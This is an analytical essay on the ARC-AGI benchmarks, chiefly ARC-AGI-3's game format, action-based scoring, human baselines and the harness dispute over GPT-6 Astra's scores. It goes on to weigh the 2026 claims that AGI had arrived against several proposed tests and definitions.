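ARC Prize suspected that models had become too familiar with the format. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. Keeping tasks private can't prevent this if they closely resemble the public ones, because a model can learn the format without seeing any of the answers. ARC Prize couldn't tell how much this familiarity had raised scores, or whether developers had intended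 it.

The format had other limits. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the puzzles represent a very specific kind of problem, with one correct answer that is reached by finding the simplest rule. Few problems outside the test are like that. For version 3, the foundation replaced the grid puzzles with games.

| Version | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
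| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | 0%, GPT-3, 2020 | 87.5%, o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | 3%, o3, April 2025 | 91.25%, competition winner, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The foundation tells the player only which moves are available and that the goal is to win. The player has to find out by experiment what the objects do and what counts as winning. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and the later ones add new elements to the earlier rules.

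The foundation hired eleven game developers and produced 135 games, which it divided into three sets, according to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anyone can play the 25 public games. Another 55 are "semi-private" because commercial models play them over the internet, which creates a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and are used to score the foundation's annual competition, in which entrants submit their code.

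Version 2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, and version 3 has more than four private games for every public one. The private games are also harder and mostly work differently, so that practice on the public games won't help much. Scores on the public games never count officially. To show why, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human players' moves.

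The designers also tried to rule out lucky wins. They wanted random moves to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The report's own example, the first level of a public game, misses that target, with a chance of 1 in 355, but first levels count for little in the scoring.

### Scoring by actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions. For a given level, let h be the number of actions in the human baseline and a the number the AI took. The technical report gives the level score as:

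S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions. An AI that takes 25 scores (20/25)², or 64%. One that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. The ratio is squared to penalise systems that try everything until something works. Without the square, the AI that took 40 actions would score 50%.

The formula, read literally, would let a very quick AI earn 132% on a level, because it squares the ratio after capping it. But the report's text puts the maximum at 115%, as does *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness that other researchers tested on the public games.

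Later levels have more weight. If an AI finishes the first k levels of a game with n levels, its score for the game is:

E = min[(1 + … + k)/(1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + … + k·Sₖ)/(1 + … + n)]

In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, and the fourth level has a weight of 4. A score of 64% on that level therefore adds 4/15 × 64%, or about 17 percentage points out of a possible 27. The game score is also capped by the levels completed, so an AI that finishes four out of five can't get more than 10/15, or 67%, however quickly it plays them. The overall score is the average across games.

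To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. According to the report, this has a negligible effect on scores, because such a slow solution would earn at most 4% on that level. But the levels come in order, so a model stopped on level two never gets to try level three, where it might have used what it had learned.

### Whose performance counts as human

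The foundation recruited members of the public and tested them at a centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and people tried about nine games on average. They received $115 to $140 for coming, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt per game, and nobody told them the games had anything to do with AI. The technical report gives the number of participants as 486, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives it as 458.

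About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Theline "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), refers to this rule and does not mean that a typical person can finish every game. People finished the public games in 145 of 342 recorded plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

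The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If there are two middle players, the foundation uses the higher count. The calculation leaves out players who gave up, because counting the moves they made before stopping would make quitting early look efficient.

On a hard level, the AI is therefore compared with the minority of testers who succeeded. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A score near 100% is far above that average, so critics can't dismiss an AI's pass by saying the human baseline is too low.

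ARC Prize originally used an even stricter baseline, comparing AI with the second-best human player on each level. But on at least one level, a lucky early choice could reduce the number of actions a player needed. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player and also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Together, these changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

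### What the harness throws away

A model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is software that sends the model each new screen, passes its moves back to the game and controls how much of the earlier play the model receives.

At launch, the foundation used a harness with no tools and the same five short sentences of instructions for every model. The best model scored 0.5%. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

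The foundation kept the harness plain because of results from a more elaborate one, which researchers at Duke University had built before launch while working with three of the public games. That harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but left it at 0% on a different one. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. That conclusion is too strong, since neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, and the harness evidently carried over to one of them.

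A model's developer also builds software around it, so the foundation had to decide which software counts as part of the model. Its president, Greg Kamradt, explained the rule in Push to Talk's interview *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. Software counts if the developer runs it behind its API, the public interface through which outside programs use the model, as long as it serves all customers and isn't aimed at ARC-AGI. The rule excludes anything added outside the API to help with the games.

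On 29 July 2026 OpenAI objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, but had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported two causes. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and the short notes beside them, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of this record once it passed 175,000 characters.

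OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and compaction summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

OpenAI had an interest in this result, but Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that harnesses built for the benchmark were not allowed, but general settings available to all API users were fair. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but thought that acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

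### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation ran it on the semi-private games with two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard harness is the same for every company. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game, but the model can carry forward only what it chooses to write in visible notes. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form the testers can't read, and compacts long histories.

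| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

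The amount of reasoning hardly affects the score with the adapter but matters a great deal without it. Oddly, without the adapter, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning (35.2%) as with a little (17.5%), which the foundation doesn't explain. Possibly, a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which remains available to it later, whereas at the low setting it reasons privately and then loses the result.

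Lost reasoning probably explains only part of the difference. At the "none" setting there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain presumably came from how the adapter handles the game's history.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), the journalist Ana Maria Constantin pointed out that many reports, including her own outlet's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison uses the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

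However, the headline is overstated. Sol had essentially the same two features in July and scored only 38.3%, on games easier than the semi-private ones. The adapter makes a big difference to Astra's score, but it can't produce 99.9% with every model.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. It now thinks leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as a person.

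Astra's notes suggest that it was working out rules and not just trying moves. It invented a compact notation for each game and recorded where it was, what it was carrying and which mechanisms to move in which order. Messick valued this kind of evidence about process. People seem to approach the games a little differently. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) asked players to think aloud and found that both people and AI often tested hypotheses, but that people explored without one more often than AI did.

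Action counts measure only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency. They show how much experience a player needed in the game, but not how much it had beforehand or how much computing it used. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. No one knows how many games, or descriptions of games, were in Astra's training data.

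### An unfair handicap or borrowed memory

There are two ways to read the gap between the scores. The first is that the standard harness adds what Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty, because it discards the model's reasoning after each move and leaves it only a few notes. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their thinking between moves. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and its customers use them that way, so the score with the adapter better reflects what the product can do.

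On the other reading, the adapter does some of the work that the test is meant to measure. In 2025 the preview page for ARC Prize's new test, *ARC-AGI-3*, listed memory among the abilities it would measure, including the ability to distil past states into future decisions, and ARC Prize listed memory again that December. If deciding what to remember is part of the test, a feature that keeps the reasoning and summarises the rest removes some of the difficulty the designers intended. ARC Prize still says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness.

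The foundation hasn't been consistent about this. Its September 2026 article lists four components of what the test measures: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Memory isn't one of them. Cronbach and Meehl's warning about people defining a construct differently applies here to the test's own makers.

The first reading is more convincing. A fair test of memory would let a player keep what it had worked out and check whether the player could still use it fifty moves later. The standard harness deletes that material, so it tests more narrowly whether the model wrote down everything it would need. The adapter contains no information about the games. It also satisfies the rule Kamradt gave in the spring, because any customer can use its features through an API.

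The 62.7% is still useful because it suggests that Astra is much worse at leaving itself good notes than at reasoning about the games. That could matter when one AI agent hands a job to another with only a written summary. Running Astra with retained reasoning but no compaction, and then with compaction but no retained reasoning, would show which of the two it relies on. It would also help to test how well people play when they have to work from notes, perhaps with a different person making each move.

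### Systems built for the games

Many teams ignored the foundation's rule and built harnesses specifically for ARC-AGI-3. *Schema* (2026), which describes one such harness, explains that academic teams could test them only on the public games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that the agent SARBLOH scored 59.4% in one run and 63.5% in another. In the first run it cleared 143 of the 183 levels, typically with about three-quarters as many actions as the human baseline. This fits the foundation's observation that AI tends either to fail or to play efficiently.

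The same paper argues that models have more trouble perceiving the scene than planning moves, because they receive the game as a grid of numbers. The foundation's technical report had said that perception was not the limiting factor, since a model with the right harness could solve some games from the same input. This shows that perception wasn't the obstacle in those games, but it doesn't show what went wrong in the others.

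ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run code. For the maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

Competition entries provide better evidence than scores on public games because they have to play hidden games. They run on limited hardware without internet access. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize, for work up to the end of June, to Tufa Labs for a small open model that played by writing Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using a single graphics card for nine hours. The entry tested guesses about the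 rules in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design choices rather than any single one.

The foundation announced the final results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. On ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams scored above 85%.

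Tufa's 72.56% is higher than Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness. The games were different, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but few people would conclude that an offline system on modest hardware has more general intelligence than OpenAI's flagship. Much of the credit belongs to the people who designed the system, and the foundation gave this reason for keeping purpose-built harnesses off its official leaderboard.

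Faisal also gives newer scores for commercial models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With adapters, the test is saturated, meaning that leading systems score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. On the standard harness, Astra still leads Gemini by 20 percentage points. The standard harness is therefore more useful for ranking models, though the ability it ranks them by may hardly matter.

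### Did the foundation say that a pass wouldn't prove AGI?

In its September article, ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but, unlike some of the executives who cited the score, did not claim it was AGI. It wrote that it had "made it clear" at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

The launch post of 25 March contains no such warning. It contrasts 100% for humans with 0.26% for AI and describes this as a gap in the ability to explore, learn and adapt. But the foundation's staff did give the warning while models still scored below 1%. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on the test, told Push to Talk, "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI." Chollet had also said in 2024 that version 1 of ARC-AGI was not "an acid test for AGI". The caveat therefore predates Astra's score, though the foundation had stated it less clearly than it remembers.

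Two of ARC Prize's other statements, taken together, would naturally lead a reader to think that Astra qualified as AGI. ARC Prize wrote on the preview page that people could declare the arrival of AGI once a system matched the learning efficiency of humans, and it later described version 3 as the first formal measure of learning efficiency in the series. The foundation can answer that its definition of AGI covers every skill a person can learn, while the games cover very few. It concedes that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. This limited coverage is called construct underrepresentation, and it is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of AGI.

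Donkers added that as long as the test stood unsolved, people could be very confident that AGI had not arrived. The foundation says that failing the test shows AGI is absent, but that passing it shows only that one obstacle has gone. This is the reverse of Turing's game, where a pass was supposed to mean much more than a failure.

OpenAI's July experiment also weakens the claim about failing. A failing score means little without proper elicitation, and the official harness had been deleting the models' reasoning, so Sol's 7.8% understated what it could do. Sol probably couldn't play at close to human level, since it reached only 38.3% with the better settings, but nobody could have known that from the official score.

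### The case for building another version

The foundation is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. It has openly described its method as finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI until none are left, though critics can call this moving the goalposts. Chollet said in 2024 that people would know AGI had arrived when such tasks became impossible to create.

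The record gives this method some support. The second version exposed a weakness in o3 that its score of 87.5% on the first had hidden, and the third showed that models struggled with unfamiliar games. An organisation that had stopped at the first version in December 2024 would have missed both. Because the games were private, Astra's result was also unlikely to have come from memorised answers. Nobody could say the same of GPT-3's result on the Winograd schemas.

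But the method guarantees a large gap between people and AI at every launch. If designers choose tasks that people can do and current AI can't, the first AI scores will be low whether AI is far from general intelligence or close to it. The 0.26% score in March 2026 was accurate for those games, but it was a poor guide to how far AI was from any milestone. The best model passed 99% less than six months later.

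The designers' expectations were also wrong. Stressing that these were personal beliefs, Donkers told Push to Talk that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would saturate version 3, and that a big laboratory would not do it with money and computing power. The prediction rested on a theory that today's models mostly memorise and recombine what they have read, and so can't learn a new game as they play. Astra's results are strong evidence against that theory, at least for games of this size.

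How long each version of ARC-AGI takes to beat may be more informative than its opening score. The first took five years, the second less than two and the third about half a year. The times shortened partly because more people were trying, with $2 million in prizes and the attention of every major laboratory, so they don't measure only the speed of AI progress.

According to Faisal, the fourth version will focus on invention, meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. The first three versions left this out. Invention will also be harder to score, because somebody has to decide whether an idea is new and whether it is any good, while a grid puzzle has one right answer and a game has a winning position.

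## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it highlighted the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 in its announcement. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that day that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

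The organisers of the 2014 chatbot contest had a pass mark, though a doubtful one. Brockman and Huang named no test, so anyone who wanted to check their claims had to decide first what they meant.

### What the two men said

Brockman hedged a good deal. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, but people had their own definitions and the idea had become "almost this blurry thing". He thought Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross most people's threshold. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he said at the launch that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

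The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term "AGI". It also says Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman's published remarks fit that finding better than The Next Web's account.

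Huang made the claim without qualification, and he had a large stake in it. Nvidia supplied the chips for Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. The Next Web points out that none of this makes the claim false.

Huang's claim is less clear. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman had proposed an unusual test to him, whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI had already arrived, Fortune (2026) reported. On a later earnings call he called the milestone senseless, according to TechSpot. Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that his September post didn't mention the billion-dollar business, and an analyst told her that such a company was still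 hypothetical.

### Older tests and the evidence from Astra

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, checked Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed. ARC Prize had run ARC-AGI-3 on Astra itself. The Society found evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain from its design.

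The evidence that a stronger model would pass the imitation game is fairly good, since GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both passed with a persona prompt and a stronger model could presumably play the same character. On a literal reading of the Lovelace test, even a weak language model would pass, because nobody at OpenAI can trace exactly why a model wrote one sentence and not another. When the test's inventors proposed it in 2001, a programmer could usually explain a program's output by pointing to its rules.

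Other old proposals require a machine to have a body or to take part in ordinary life for a long time. In the coffee test, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, people often attribute this test to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the robot student test, a robot must enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and earn a degree. The employment test, from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, measures the share of ordinary human jobs that a machine could do acceptably.

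The AGI Society lists evaluations of Astra in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. None of those areas includes making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or taking a degree course, and a benchmark of work tasks only loosely resembles holding a job. A failure at the coffee test would also be hard to interpret, because a clumsy robot hand could cause it as easily as a lack of understanding.

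The Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI disclosed a Navier–Stokes proof within days of the two statements, but the proof was found by a stronger internal model, not Astra. It is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it isn't evidence that Astra is AGI.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard that testers can score. It defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

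To turn this into a number, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on which test scores tend to correlate. They took ten abilities from it: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. They adapted psychologists' tests for people to measure each ability, and made each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

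Of the definitions in use, this one comes closest to what Cronbach and Meehl wanted, because it ties the construct to a theory backed by decades of evidence. But that evidence comes from people. Nobody has shown that a machine's abilities divide up in the same way, or that a machine that scores high on one test of an ability has the rest of that ability, as a person usually would.

Adding up the ten scores also hides gaps. A person who couldn't form new memories would need constant care, but a system with the same deficit could still score 90%. The scale deliberately leaves out physical skill, and its scores are weak evidence of whether anyone could rely on the system for a week's work.

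GPT-5 came out more than a year before Astra, so its 57% is no guide to what Astra would score. Memory may still be Astra's weak point. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra lost what it had learned in the ARC games at the end of each run. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) similarly says that Astra invented notations for the games but couldn't build on them from one task to the next. If they are right, Astra would still lose most of those ten points.

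### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reporters covering Astra gave different versions of this definition. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, wrote that the system had to do all such work at least as well as people, while The Next Web gave the charter's standard as systems generally smarter than humans. A system that outperformed people at most paid work but couldn't do plumbing could meet the charter's definition but not Forlini's.

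OpenAI's closest test is GDPval, introduced in 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy supply tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compare the AI's version with one by an experienced person, without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2's version matched or beat the human one in 70.9% of comparisons.

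OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). The company therefore had no published score on the test nearest to its own definition of AGI when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. It did publish other work-related results, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Neither figure can be converted into a share of economically valuable work.

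Even an excellent GDPval score would not show that an AI can do a whole job. Each task comes with clear instructions and ends when the AI hands in a document, whereas an employee has to notice what needs doing and deal with the consequences. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours if it had to succeed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. Most employers would want better than 80%. In the same article, Huxiu also reports that an AI running a San Francisco shop fell behind with the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

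Economic value is also an awkward target because it shifts as machines improve. When machines learn to do a kind of work cheaply, the price of that work falls, and work that machines can't do makes up a larger share of the remaining value. A system could therefore improve for years without getting much closer to meeting this definition.

### Ten tasks and a bet

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and sceptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

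| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who isn't a programmer |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

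Only six of the tasks are ordinary or expert ones, so a system must also complete at least two of the four hardest, which hardly anyone alive could do. Roytburg presents the list as a way of making concrete the well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Marcus helped write both the bet and the definition, but the bet came ten months earlier and is far more demanding.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The objection is fair against anyone who treats failure on the tasks as proof that AGI is absent, but it doesn't apply to the bet, because Marcus and Brundage only said what success would show.

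The bet avoids a problem that has held up the forecasting question about "weakly general AI", where the verdict can be delayed because nobody has tried a single Atari game. The bet's judges have to decide whether AI could do a task with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's effort, even if no company has tried it. But they also have to decide what counts as Pulitzer-calibre, and the rules give them broad discretion. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

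The bet has more than a year to run. 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that in September Marcus credited Astra with only one or two of the tasks. Marcus is a party to the bet, and his count may be low. OpenAI used Astra to put its Navier–Stokes proof into checkable form, which is the kind of work the last task describes, and the ARC-AGI-3 games are at least a start on learning new video games. Still, the rules for the proof task suggest requiring 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and "almost any new video game" covers much more than puzzles on a coloured grid.

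### The case that human-level AI is already here

Months before Astra, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (2026), a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego. They argued that current language models had general intelligence by any reasonable standard, including Turing's. (Leon Bergen isn't the Bergen who ran the three-party Turing tests.)

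Their argument starts from what people mean when they call each other intelligent. No human can do everything; Einstein, for example, couldn't speak Mandarin. A person has general intelligence by being good enough at enough different things, so a definition that requires perfection, or expertise in every field, would exclude every human. People also judge each other's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting anyone's brain. Chen and colleagues thought the same standards should apply to machines.

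They then pointed out that one model can hold a conversation, write programs, solve competition mathematics and explain a poem in dozens of languages. A separate trick might account for any one of these abilities, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if each had its own, and general ability is the simpler explanation. The case has become stronger since they wrote, because AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

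The argument assumes that a trick that works on one test won't help on the next. But most AI benchmarks share three features: they are short, they come with clear instructions, and somebody has already decided what a good answer looks like. If models have a weakness that these conditions hide, a hundred benchmarks could all fail to reveal it.

Chen and colleagues also answered several standard objections. One is that a language model has no body. They replied that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence. Another is that models need far more data than a child. They replied that how a system acquired an ability is a separate question from whether the system has it.

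Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the arrival of AGI even earlier. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. This is a coherent way to use the term, but it makes the arrival of AGI much less significant than Huang's post made it sound.

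### Replies to the Nature comment

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that later definitions based on benchmarks or economic work weakened it.

According to Huxiu, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the name AGI to a group of researchers in the early 2000s, and they then discovered that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. Part of Gubrud's definition was that AGI could be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. So the practical, economic sense of AGI is at least as old as the one that Quattrociocchi and colleagues defend.

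Their evidence about performance is stronger. They cite a study of medical AI in which models still answered correctly after researchers removed key information from the questions, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. Elazar and colleagues found much the same with fragments of Winograd schemas. If a model can answer without the relevant facts but becomes unreliable after a small change in presentation, the test probably isn't measuring the ability it was meant to measure.

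They also compared how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a confident answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' answers don't come from judgment. A different process can still be intelligent, as French's helicopters show, but this difference would matter to anyone who relied on a model when the evidence was poor.

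Other parts of the reply are less convincing now. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's proofs of some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because such problems may have stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. That clearly isn't true of the problems AI has solved since. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But this is a forecast, and a capable system can take years to affect productivity while firms work out how to use it.

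Two of the researchers who helped establish AGI as a field don't think today's models qualify either. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Being limited to what Goertzel can do is an odd reason to deny that a system has human-level intelligence, because most people can't do what he does at any speed.

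### Disputes about evidence and disputes about the word

Some of these disagreements would end if everybody saw the same results, but others would carry on regardless.

| Disagreement | About | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can Astra use next month what it learns today? | Evidence | Tests spread over weeks |
| Can it do most office jobs without supervision? | Evidence | Trials in real workplaces |
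| Do its scores survive small changes to the questions? | Evidence | New and reworded questions |
| Does AGI have to make coffee? | Meaning | Agreement on a definition |
| Is the standard an ordinary adult or a Nobel laureate? | Meaning | Agreement on a definition |
| Does it matter how much a system had to read first? | Meaning | Agreement on a definition |

Bach and Agüera y Arcas, for example, both know that language models learn from enormous amounts of text. They disagree about whether that counts against a model, and no experiment on Astra would change either man's mind. Forrester and Marcus likewise had the same ARC-AGI-3 scores. Forrester announced that Astra had reached the first stage of the definition it published in August 2025. That stage is modest, requiring a system to work within one domain under close supervision. Marcus used a list of requirements that Astra had barely begun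 to meet.

Huxiu argues that the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves that it hasn't, because people would stop arguing if a system had reached AGI. That would follow only if everyone used the same criteria for AGI.

Roytburg describes using interest rates to look for evidence of AGI without settling its definition. The economist Basil Halperin expects AI that greatly speeds up growth to raise real interest rates by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Rates have risen since 2021, but Astra's release barely moved them, and another study found that long-term yields have on average fallen around major model releases. Interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors may be wrong. The test also concerns growth, which could stay low for a while even if every researcher agreed that a system was AGI.

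### When the word was worth money

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights covered only systems that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to object.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit, reportedly the most its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive.

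Profit is a very poor measure of intelligence because it depends on prices, competitors and the cost of chips. A product with little intelligence could pass the test if it had no rivals, and a highly intelligent one would fail if its makers gave it away. The test made more sense as a contract term, since its purpose there was to determine when the investors had received their share.

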